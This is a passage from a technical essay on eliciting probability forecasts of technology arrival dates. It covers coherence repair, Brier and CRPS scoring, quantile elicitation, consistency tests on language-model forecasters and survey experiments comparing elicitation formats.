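| Overall mean | 2048 | 2045.8 | 2047.7 |
| Chance of arrival after 2040 | 42% | 44% | 50% |
| Mean if by 2040 | 2034 | 2034.1 | 2034.1 |
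| Mean if later | 2060 | 2060.9 | 2061.3 |

Both sets of repaired answers are coherent, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. The analyst chooses between a 44% and a 50% chance of arrival after 2040 by judging how reliable each of the forecaster's answers is. He can ask her how sure she is of each one, or repeat a question on another day and see how much her answer changes.

Giving every answer the same weight does not avoid the choice, because the result then depends on the units. If he writes her probability as 0.42 and sets every s to 1, a change of one unit in the probability counts the same as a change of one year, so nearly all of the correction falls on the probability, which rises to 54%. If he writes it as 42 instead, it rises only to 42.5%, and the overall mean moves to 2046.1.

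Least squares can also produce beliefs that nobody holds. If the forecaster gives a 58% chance of arrival by 2040 and 50% by 2050, the nearest coherent pair is 54% for both dates, which leaves no chance of arrival in the 2040s. The analyst should show her any repaired answers before using them.

There is still a sense in which the repair cannot lose. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* proves that for any contradictory set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. The 2007 paper covers a broad class of scoring rules, including the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Averaged over questions, this is the Brier score, and lower is better. The total squared errors for the two pairs of answers are:

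| Arrival | 58% and 50% | 54% and 54% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 0.426 | 0.423 |
| 2040 to 2050 | 0.586 | 0.503 |
| After 2050 | 0.586 | 0.583 |

The repaired pair does better in every row, but in two rows by only 0.003. The guarantee covers only the pair's total, not each answer. If 58% was a sound judgement and 50% a mistake, the repair has made the better answer worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with an example about elections. It matters to anyone who needs only the 2040 figure.

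### Showing the forecaster what her answers imply

Coherent answers can still imply something the forecaster doesn't believe. In 2020, readers of an online forum discussed a published AI timeline that gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next 15 years and a further 40% in the 10 years after that. These numbers pass every test above. But one reader found it odd to put so little probability on the first period and so much on the second, which seemed to require a strong view about how the next two decades would go. Others noticed that an older version of the timeline had put 40% into only five years. One said the pattern was much more obvious in a plot.

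The yearly probability in that timeline jumps from 0.7% to 4% after year 15. If there is no arrival in the first 15 years, the chance of arrival in the next 10 is 40/90 = 44%. A forecaster who expected computers to become powerful enough around then could defend the jump, but one who had simply picked round dates for 10% and 50% would probably want to smooth it.

Feedback does not always lead to a revision. In a related discussion, a reader asked a forecaster with a median of about 2035 whether his chance of AGI after 2040, given none before then, was really as low as his curve suggested. The forecaster, who had not stated this probability directly, read it off the curve as about 30%. He said it might be too low but felt about right, because by then research might have stagnated or a war might have derailed it.

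An interviewer can therefore turn the fitted curve back into conditional questions. For the 2030 forecaster, these might ask about the chance of arrival in each decade, the chance if the previous decade has passed without it, and the remaining wait at several dates. It is safer to ask a question such as "Is it more likely to come in the 2030s or the 2040s?" before revealing the implied figure, since people may agree to a number because a computer produced it.

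### Are coherent people more accurate?

If contradictions are a sign of careless thinking or limited knowledge, people who contradict themselves less should also forecast better. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) compared superforecasters with less accurate forecasters and with undergraduates who had no forecasting experience. The superforecasters did as well as or better than the others on tests of coherence. This is a comparison of groups, so it doesn't show that training forecasters to avoid contradictions would make them more accurate.

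Repairing one person's answers by removing the contradictions seems to make them somewhat more accurate. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* reports that Osherson and Vardi found this improvement, and a further one when they combined the forecasts of the whole panel. The method of repair made little difference on one dataset, where two algorithms gave Brier scores of 0.276 and 0.272.

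When several people answer, the analyst can also give more weight to those who contradict themselves less. Suppose one person gives an event a 30% chance and its opposite 70%, while another gives 60% to both. The second person's nearest coherent answers are 50% and 50%. A plain average of the repaired answers gives the event a 40% chance. If the analyst gives the first person four times the weight, because her answers needed no repair, the average is 34%.

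Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) extended this approach in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018), their weighting improved accuracy more than an unweighted average did. Mellers and colleagues put the benefit in this line of research at more than 30% relative to a simple average. That figure combines the gain from repairing each person's answers with the gain from giving more weight to better judges. An analyst with one forecaster can expect only the gain from repair.

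### Consistency tests on language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of related questions, each in a separate session, so that it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. This makes language models convenient for studying whether more coherent answers are also more accurate and which repairs work, although the results may not apply to people.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks on eight models. They counted a failure when the contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and 47% of the checks that the answers for different scenarios average to the unconditional answer.

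The check that tracked accuracy best was a version of the fifth test above, that P(A) × P(B | A) should equal P(A and B). Across the forecasters, the size of the violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check on scenario averages, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. These figures don't establish that one check is better in general, because few forecasters took part and stronger models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. But they are some reason for an interviewer with time for only one extra question to ask for a joint probability.

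*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to forecast better. The model's average violation on the same ten checks fell by 15%, although its answers about events and their opposites became less consistent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two checks: whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes fitted together, and whether an outcome that implied another was given a probability no higher than the other's.

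In a 2026 study, Andrews and Sarkar gave each of 15 models 60 days of a company's share returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next day. The distance from coherence varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in a similar order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

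They studied one model, GPT-OSS-120B, in more detail. When they asked about all 14 events in one request, the model's contradictions almost disappeared. Adding an irrelevant remark to each question, such as a gut feeling that the chance was around 70%, made the contradictions worse. Chance variation was not their main cause, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. Asking everything together may only make it easier for a model to keep its numbers consistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence within one conversation as a weaker requirement than coherence across separate ones. The same caution applies to a person who fills in a whole table at once.

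### What repair does for accuracy

Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove inconsistencies between the answers. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs on 1,587 questions from mid-2026, using GPT-5.1 with web search as the forecaster. For each question, another language model wrote logically related ones, and GPT-5.1 answered them all separately, with reasons. The last column of the table shows the change in one kind of contradiction, where an event has a higher probability than a broader event that includes it.

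| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent answers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate answers to each question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Small model trained to reconcile the answers, using the reasons | −9.3% | −83% |
| The same, without the reasons | −2.7% | −79% |
| The same, with the reasons but no penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −37% |

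Removing every contradiction by least squares improved accuracy only slightly, and having GPT-5.1 remove them all reduced it. The trained model did best when it could read the reasons behind the conflicting answers, whether or not its training penalised contradictions. Its advantage over averaging ten answers was not statistically significant, so averaging may be nearly as accurate. The reasons made a large difference, which supports asking a forecaster why she gave two conflicting answers before adjusting them by formula.

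### Coherent answers that are wrong

Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who was certain that every share price would rise by exactly 150% would be coherent. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone who answers 50% to every question passes several of their checks. A forecaster who puts all her probability on 2035 and one who puts it all on 2135 can both pass every test in this section.

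*Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) measured how much error such tests miss. Chen and Li invented 1,000 small worlds with enough information to calculate the right probability exactly, then put equivalent questions to four AI systems. Kev gave the most accurate answers overall but was far from the most coherent. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by an average of 51 percentage points, compared with 9 points for Jev, a less accurate system.

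In one case, the right probability was 69%. Jev gave 84% when Chen and Li asked about the event directly and 97% when they asked it to choose between two options. An analyst could infer from the 13-point gap alone that the average error was at least 6.5 points, but it was actually 21. Across the four systems, an analyst could detect only 11% to 52% of the average error from disagreement between the two forms of question. Averaging Jev's two answers gives 90.5%, which removes the contradiction but is still 21 points too high.

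## Scoring the answers and comparing the method with direct questions

Coherence tests can miss large errors, so an analyst must eventually compare forecasts with what happened. A scoring rule turns each comparison into a number. Paying the forecaster according to that number gives her a reason to answer carefully, but a badly chosen rule also gives her a reason to answer a different question from the one the interviewer asked.

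### Penalties for the mean and the median

Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 40% chance of arriving in 2034, 30% in 2038 and 30% in 2050. Her mean date is 2040 and her median is 2038. The table gives her expected penalty for four possible answers, in squared years and in years.

| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 81.6 | 6.0 |
| 2038 | 49.6 | 5.2 |
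| 2040 | 45.6 | 6.0 |
| 2050 | 145.6 | 10.0 |

Under squared error, her best answer is the mean of her distribution, provided the variance is finite. The expected squared error of an answer x is Var(T) + (x − μ)², where μ is the mean, and only the second term depends on x. Under absolute error, her best answer is the median. Moving her answer a year later reduces the error by a year if the technology comes after that and increases it by a year if it comes before, so she should keep moving her answer until the technology is equally likely to come before or after it.

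In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset to show what happens when the penalty doesn't match the question. A statistician gave the correct mean every day, while a pessimist always said 0.05. The pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. A forecaster who knew what the statistician knew but gave medians scored 0.86. Gneiting recommends either announcing the penalty in advance or naming the quantity wanted and using a penalty that matches it. An interviewer who asks for a "best guess" and chooses the penalty later follows neither recommendation.

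### Cancelling the score when the condition fails

For a question such as "If it has not come by 2035, when would you expect it?", the interviewer can charge the squared error if the condition holds and cancel the charge if it fails. With C for the condition, the expected penalty is

P(C) × E[(x − T)² | C]

The forecaster's answer doesn't affect P(C), so her best answer is her conditional mean. In the example, 2038 and 2050 are equally likely once 2034 is ruled out, so her best answer is 2044, with an expected penalty of 21.6. If she ignored the condition and gave her overall mean of 2040, her expected penalty would be 31.2. If the penalty were the absolute error, cancelled in the same way, her best answer would be her conditional median.

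An analyst can also cancel scores by accident. Suppose he cares most about late arrivals, so he scores everyone's overall median only on technologies that arrived after 2045. The forecaster's best answer is then 2050, even though her median is 2038. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) constructs penalties that give more weight to a region of interest but still make the true mean or quantile the best answer.

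A cancelled score works less well when the condition is unlikely to hold. If the condition has a 2% chance of holding, an answer ten years from the conditional mean adds 100 to the penalty when the score counts, but only 2 on average, so the forecaster has little reason to think hard. Multiplying the penalty by 50 restores the average but exposes her to a small chance of a very large loss. Either way, the analyst can check her accuracy in only about one case out of 50.

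Distant dates cause a different problem. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) consider forecasts that must be scored by a fixed date, whether or not the event has happened. They prove that a suitable score still exists for quantiles but not for means. In the example, moving the 30% chance from 2050 to 2130 moves the mean from 2040 to 2064 but changes nothing anyone could observe by 2040, so no score settled in 2040 can reward the correct mean in both cases. The median is 2038 in both cases, and the analyst can reward it by treating every later date, forecast or actual, as 2040 before calculating the absolute error.

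This affects which conditional questions to ask. The analyst can settle the score for "If it comes by 2040, when would you expect it on average?" in 2040, because he will know by then whether the technology came and, if so, when. "If it has not come by 2040, when would you expect it?" may take decades to settle, and if the technology never comes, there is no date to score the answer against.

### When the forecaster can affect the condition

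The argument for cancelled scores relies on the forecaster being unable to change the chance that the condition holds. Suppose a government asks her for the arrival date with heavy funding and without it, and will fund the work only if her answers suggest that funding would help enough. She is very unsure about the date with funding but can predict the date without it well. She can persuade the government not to fund the work by giving a falsely late date for the funded case. The score for that false answer is then cancelled, and only her answer for the unfunded case is scored.

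Economists have a similar problem in experiments where people choose an action and then predict its result. *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) discusses a contest in which people choose between payment per correct answer and a tournament. Someone facing three much stronger opponents would probably earn more from payment per correct answer. But if she enters the tournament, she can predict with near certainty that she will come last, so a reward for accurate predictions might tempt her to enter.

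Their remedy, the counterfactual scoring rule, is to ask her what result she would expect under each possible action and to score every answer by squared error, whichever action she takes. She also receives her ordinary payment from the task. The total penalty for her predictions doesn't depend on her choice of action, so it cannot distort that choice. Chen and colleagues prove that this works for any task and any question in their model, which has a finite number of actions and possible states of the world.

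The extra questions don't always have to cover every action. Suppose the forecaster first names a date x years from 2030, and the interviewer then wants to know what squared error she expects. Her expected error is

E[(x − T)²] = x² − 2x E[T] + E[T²]

so it is enough to ask for her mean wait and her mean squared wait, neither of which depends on x. In the three-date example these are 10 and 145.6. For x = 8, the formula gives 64 − 160 + 145.6 = 49.6, as in the table. In general, the number of questions needed is at most the number of independent patterns in the results across actions (the rank of a matrix with a row for each action and a column for each state).

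Chen and colleagues give a stricter condition for cases where the experimenter has to use a fixed list of questions. For each action, a reversible linear conversion must turn the questions into quantities that either don't depend on the action or equal the task's payoff plus an amount that doesn't depend on it. This condition is always sufficient. It is also necessary under further assumptions about the task if the scheme has to keep working when the questions change slightly.

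These results are theorems, and the paper does not test whether people can answer the extra questions well. The rule also requires the experimenter to know what would have happened under every action. The contest meets this requirement because everyone's performance is on record. In the funding problem, nobody will observe the arrival date under the decision the government did not make, so the rule cannot solve it.

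### Paying for several point predictions

With unequal penalties for early and late errors, an interviewer can obtain other quantiles besides the median. Suppose the forecaster loses a points for each year that her answer is too early and b for each year that it is too late. Moving the answer x a year later saves a if arrival comes later still, and costs b if it comes earlier. The two balance when a(1 − F(x)) = bF(x), so her best answer satisfies

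F(x) = a / (a + b)

She should give her lower quartile if dates that are too early are penalized a third as heavily as dates that are too late, her median if both are penalized equally, and her upper quartile if dates that are too early are penalized three times as heavily. On the 2030 forecaster's curve with growing waits, these are about 2033, 2038 and 2048, the same dates she gave in repeated halving.

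Eyting and Schmidt (2019) propose this in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*. They start each prediction with a stock of points and stop deducting at zero, so the stock has to be large enough. That is difficult to ensure when arrival dates have long tails. Suppose the stock for the upper quartile runs out when arrival is 21 years later than her answer. Her score is then the same whether arrival is 21 or 100 years later, and her best answer moves from late 2047 to the middle of 2043. An analyst who recorded that date as her 75% point would be wrong, because it is the 67.5% point on her curve.

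People who dislike risk may also distort their answers. Eyting and Schmidt deal with this by using the points to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, solves the same problem with a random draw. For a median, the interviewer picks a random date between, say, 2030 and 2130. If the date is later than the forecaster's stated median, she wins the prize if the technology has arrived by then. Otherwise she wins it on a coin toss. If she says 2045 when her median is 2038, and the draw is 2042, she gets the coin toss even though she believes the technology has a 64% chance of arriving by 2042. Every draw leads to either the prize or nothing, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter.

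An interviewer who pays for the probabilities of several ranges can choose one range at random and reward only the answer for that range. Since any range might be chosen, the person answering does best to be honest about all of them. *Eliciting a Distribution* gives an example using quiz scores.

Eyting and Schmidt tested their proposal on 282 people, mostly students, in a Frankfurt laboratory. Participants predicted five quantities, including the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and a past temperature in the city. Some gave three point predictions with unequal penalties, and others gave the probabilities of four fixed ranges. Everyone answered once, received weak or strong extra information, and answered again.

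Fixed ranges produced overconfident distributions in eight of 15 comparisons, and point predictions did so in none. But point predictions of the number of dots and the temperature tended to err in one direction, and those for the dots gave clearly less accurate distributions than fixed ranges did. Uninformed participants did better with fixed ranges, probably because the ranges gave them a useful hint about plausible values. When participants had strong information, point predictions were generally at least as accurate, except for the dots. People also gave their first set of point predictions 25% faster. The comparisons used whichever of four types of curve suited each method best, which an analyst couldn't determine before knowing the outcomes.

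### Building the whole distribution

*Lay understanding of probability distributions* (Goldstein and Rothschild, 2014) reports the experiment most favourable to asking for a whole distribution. The researchers recruited 619 adults online and showed each of them 100 numbers between 1 and 10, one at a time, for 0.6 seconds each. The numbers came from one of six distributions, some symmetrical and some strongly skewed. Participants then predicted a new sample of 100 numbers from the same distribution.

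One group placed 100 virtual balls in ten columns, and the researchers calculated statistics from the placements. Other groups answered direct questions. Some imagined the new sample in order from smallest to largest and gave the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th balls. Others gave the mean, or limits that they were 90% certain a single new ball would not fall below or exceed.

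| Measure | Whole distribution | Direct questions about positions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Exactly correct answers | 49% | 26% |
| Answers wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| True values inside the 80% range | about 82% | 48% |

The average error was also 70% larger when people stated the mean directly than when it was calculated from the balls. Only about 40% of the people asked about positions gave answers that never fell as the position rose. Even when Goldstein and Rothschild kept only those people, individual errors were 26% larger than in the ball group, although the two groups' average answers were equally accurate. The order in which the numbers appeared also affected the direct answers more than the ball answers.

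These large differences count against the assumption that someone who cannot draw a curve should answer smaller questions instead. Placing balls is easier than drawing a curve, and people who did it seemed to know much more about the distribution than their direct answers suggested. An interviewer should therefore try it with a forecaster, for example by asking her to distribute 20 or 100 counters among future time periods.

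However, the task was easier than forecasting an arrival date, because participants had just seen the data, every possible value had its own column, and no value lay outside the range. For arrival dates, the interviewer has to choose the periods, and that choice can change the answers. The last period also has no end, so an analyst using the ball method still has to decide how to spread the share placed in it.

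### Five formats in online surveys

Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021), in *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys*, compared the ball method with shorter sets of questions. About 3,600 online participants each saw 100 invented election results, drawn from a symmetrical or a skewed distribution with a small or a large spread. They then answered in one of five formats:

- the most likely result, lower and upper bounds, and the probabilities of falling outside those bounds, a format proposed by the economist Charles Manski;
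- the median and quartiles, followed by a check that the four ranges seemed equally likely;
- 100 balls placed in bins;
- the most likely result and the probabilities of falling below 40% and above 60%;
- the same with narrower limits, 45% and 55%.

The researchers fitted a curve to the answers in each format and measured each curve's distance from the true distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The main results include only people who passed two attention checks, about 60% of the sample. The table shows the sum of the divergences for the small and large spreads.

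| Format | Symmetrical distributions | Skewed distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds, then their probabilities | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Median and quartiles, with a check | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Balls in bins | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Fixed limits, wide | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Fixed limits, narrow | 0.55 | 0.93 |

Manski's format had the lowest total, followed by quartiles and then balls. It did especially well on skewed distributions, which are more like a forecaster's beliefs about arrival dates. For the skewed distribution with small spread, the true mean was a 67% vote share, and the fitted mean was 67% with Manski's format and 60% with the balls. The check helped the quartile format considerably. Without it, that format's divergence for the skewed distribution with large spread rose from 0.47 to 0.98.

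These results are compatible with Goldstein and Rothschild's. Goldstein and Rothschild compared the balls with questions about positions that included neither a check nor a request for confidence in a stated range. They measured the error in each person's answers, while Leemann and colleagues mainly measured how well the average answers matched the truth. Together, the experiments suggest that building a distribution works better than stating its statistics unaided, but that a few well-chosen questions with feedback can work as well as building one, or better.

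The second experiment helped the shorter formats because Leemann and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to every set of answers, and the invented results also came from beta distributions. Three or five answers could therefore determine a curve of the correct type. In contrast, when a forecaster gives three dates, the analyst's choices largely determine the tail of her distribution.

None of these experiments tested conditional questions. Goldstein and Rothschild's participants never gave a median for one half of the distribution, or a mean given that the number was above 5. Eyting and Schmidt's participants did answer again after learning, say, the results of six of the ten dice, but they did not have to suppose those results. The asthma case used a conditional method, but had no distribution elicited directly for comparison.

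A researcher could test conditional questions by adapting Goldstein and Rothschild's design. Participants would watch 100 waiting times, then build a distribution with balls, answer three halving questions, or give a probability and two conditional means. The researcher would know the correct answer to every question. The test would show whether people can report conditional features of data they have seen, but not whether conditional questions help them think about an event that has never happened.

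### Breaking an estimate into parts

Other experiments tested a principle behind many conditional methods, that people judge the parts of a problem better than the whole. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated quantities directly and the other estimated components that the researchers then combined. The combined estimates were more accurate, especially for quantities that people knew little about.

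MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found in *Judgmental Decomposition* that splitting a problem into parts improves estimates only for some problems. In their reanalysis of two earlier studies, multiplying separately estimated components improved accuracy on nine problems with very large and uncertain answers, but not on six others. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting the problem helped when the answer was extreme and uncertain, but often made estimates worse when it was not.

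These studies are only indirect evidence about conditional questions, because they compared single estimates of quantities rather than probability distributions, and their component questions did not ask forecasters to suppose anything about when an event happens. But they suggest that splitting a question is a poor default when the forecaster can already answer it well.

The forecaster's mean date illustrates why. With the typical errors assumed in the least-squares repair, her direct answer is off by 3 years. The mean can also be calculated from her chance of arrival after 2040 and her early and late means. If the errors in those three answers are unrelated, the calculated mean is off by only about 1.9 years, so splitting the question helps. But if the typical error in her late mean is 8 years instead of 3, the calculated mean is off by about 3.6 years, and the direct answer is better.

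### Scoring a rebuilt distribution

Once an outcome is known, the analyst can score the whole rebuilt curve instead of the separate answers. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For an arrival after t years, it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

where 1{s ≥ t} is 1 from the arrival onwards and 0 before it. The formula adds up the squared errors of the forecaster's probabilities for arrival by every date, so it is a Brier score spread over time. Lower is better, and the result is in years. If the forecaster names a single date with certainty, it equals her absolute error.

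The forecaster with three possible dates scores 2.5 if the technology comes in 2034, 1.7 if it comes in 2038 and 6.5 if it comes in 2050. Someone certain of 2038 scores 4, 0 and 12 in the same cases. The certain forecaster scores better if the technology comes in 2038, but averaged over the first forecaster's probabilities, the first forecast scores 3.5 and the certain one 5.2. The scoring rule is proper, meaning that nobody can expect to improve their score by reporting something they don't believe.

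The logarithmic score, −ln f(t), is also proper, but it uses only the density at the date of arrival. Eyting and Schmidt advise against it for rebuilt distributions because that density depends heavily on which curve the analyst chooses. For example, on the maximum entropy curve through the 2030 forecaster's quartiles, with a latest date of 2100, her logarithmic score would be 3.7 if arrival came just before her upper quartile and 5.3, which is worse, if it came just after, while her CRPS would hardly change.

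Scoring a forecast by its density at the actual date, rather than the logarithm of that density, is not proper. Taggart and colleagues simulated predictions of when 10,000 products would fail. One forecaster gave the correct distribution for her information, while another with the same information gave one that was too early and too narrow. The first rightly got the better CRPS (0.50 against 0.58, where lower is better), but the second got the better density score.

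If the technology has not arrived when the analyst scores the forecast, he can stop the CRPS integral at that date. Suppose he scores the three-date forecast in 2040 and nothing has arrived. The forecaster gave a 40% chance of arrival by each date from 2034 to 2038 and 70% from then until 2040, so her score is 4 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.7² = 1.6. Someone who was certain the technology would arrive in 2035 scores 5. This also works for a forecaster who gives some probability to "never", because the formula needs only her probabilities of arrival by each date up to 2040.

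The score from a single arrival depends heavily on luck, so the analyst needs many outcomes to judge a method. He can also use these outcomes to check for overconfidence, by reading from each rebuilt curve the probability of arrival by the actual date. If the curves are well calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. A larger variance means that too many outcomes fell in the tails and the curves were too narrow. To test whether conditional questions help, he should collect both a rebuilt and a directly built distribution for each question, randomise their order, and compare their scores on events that resolve within months.
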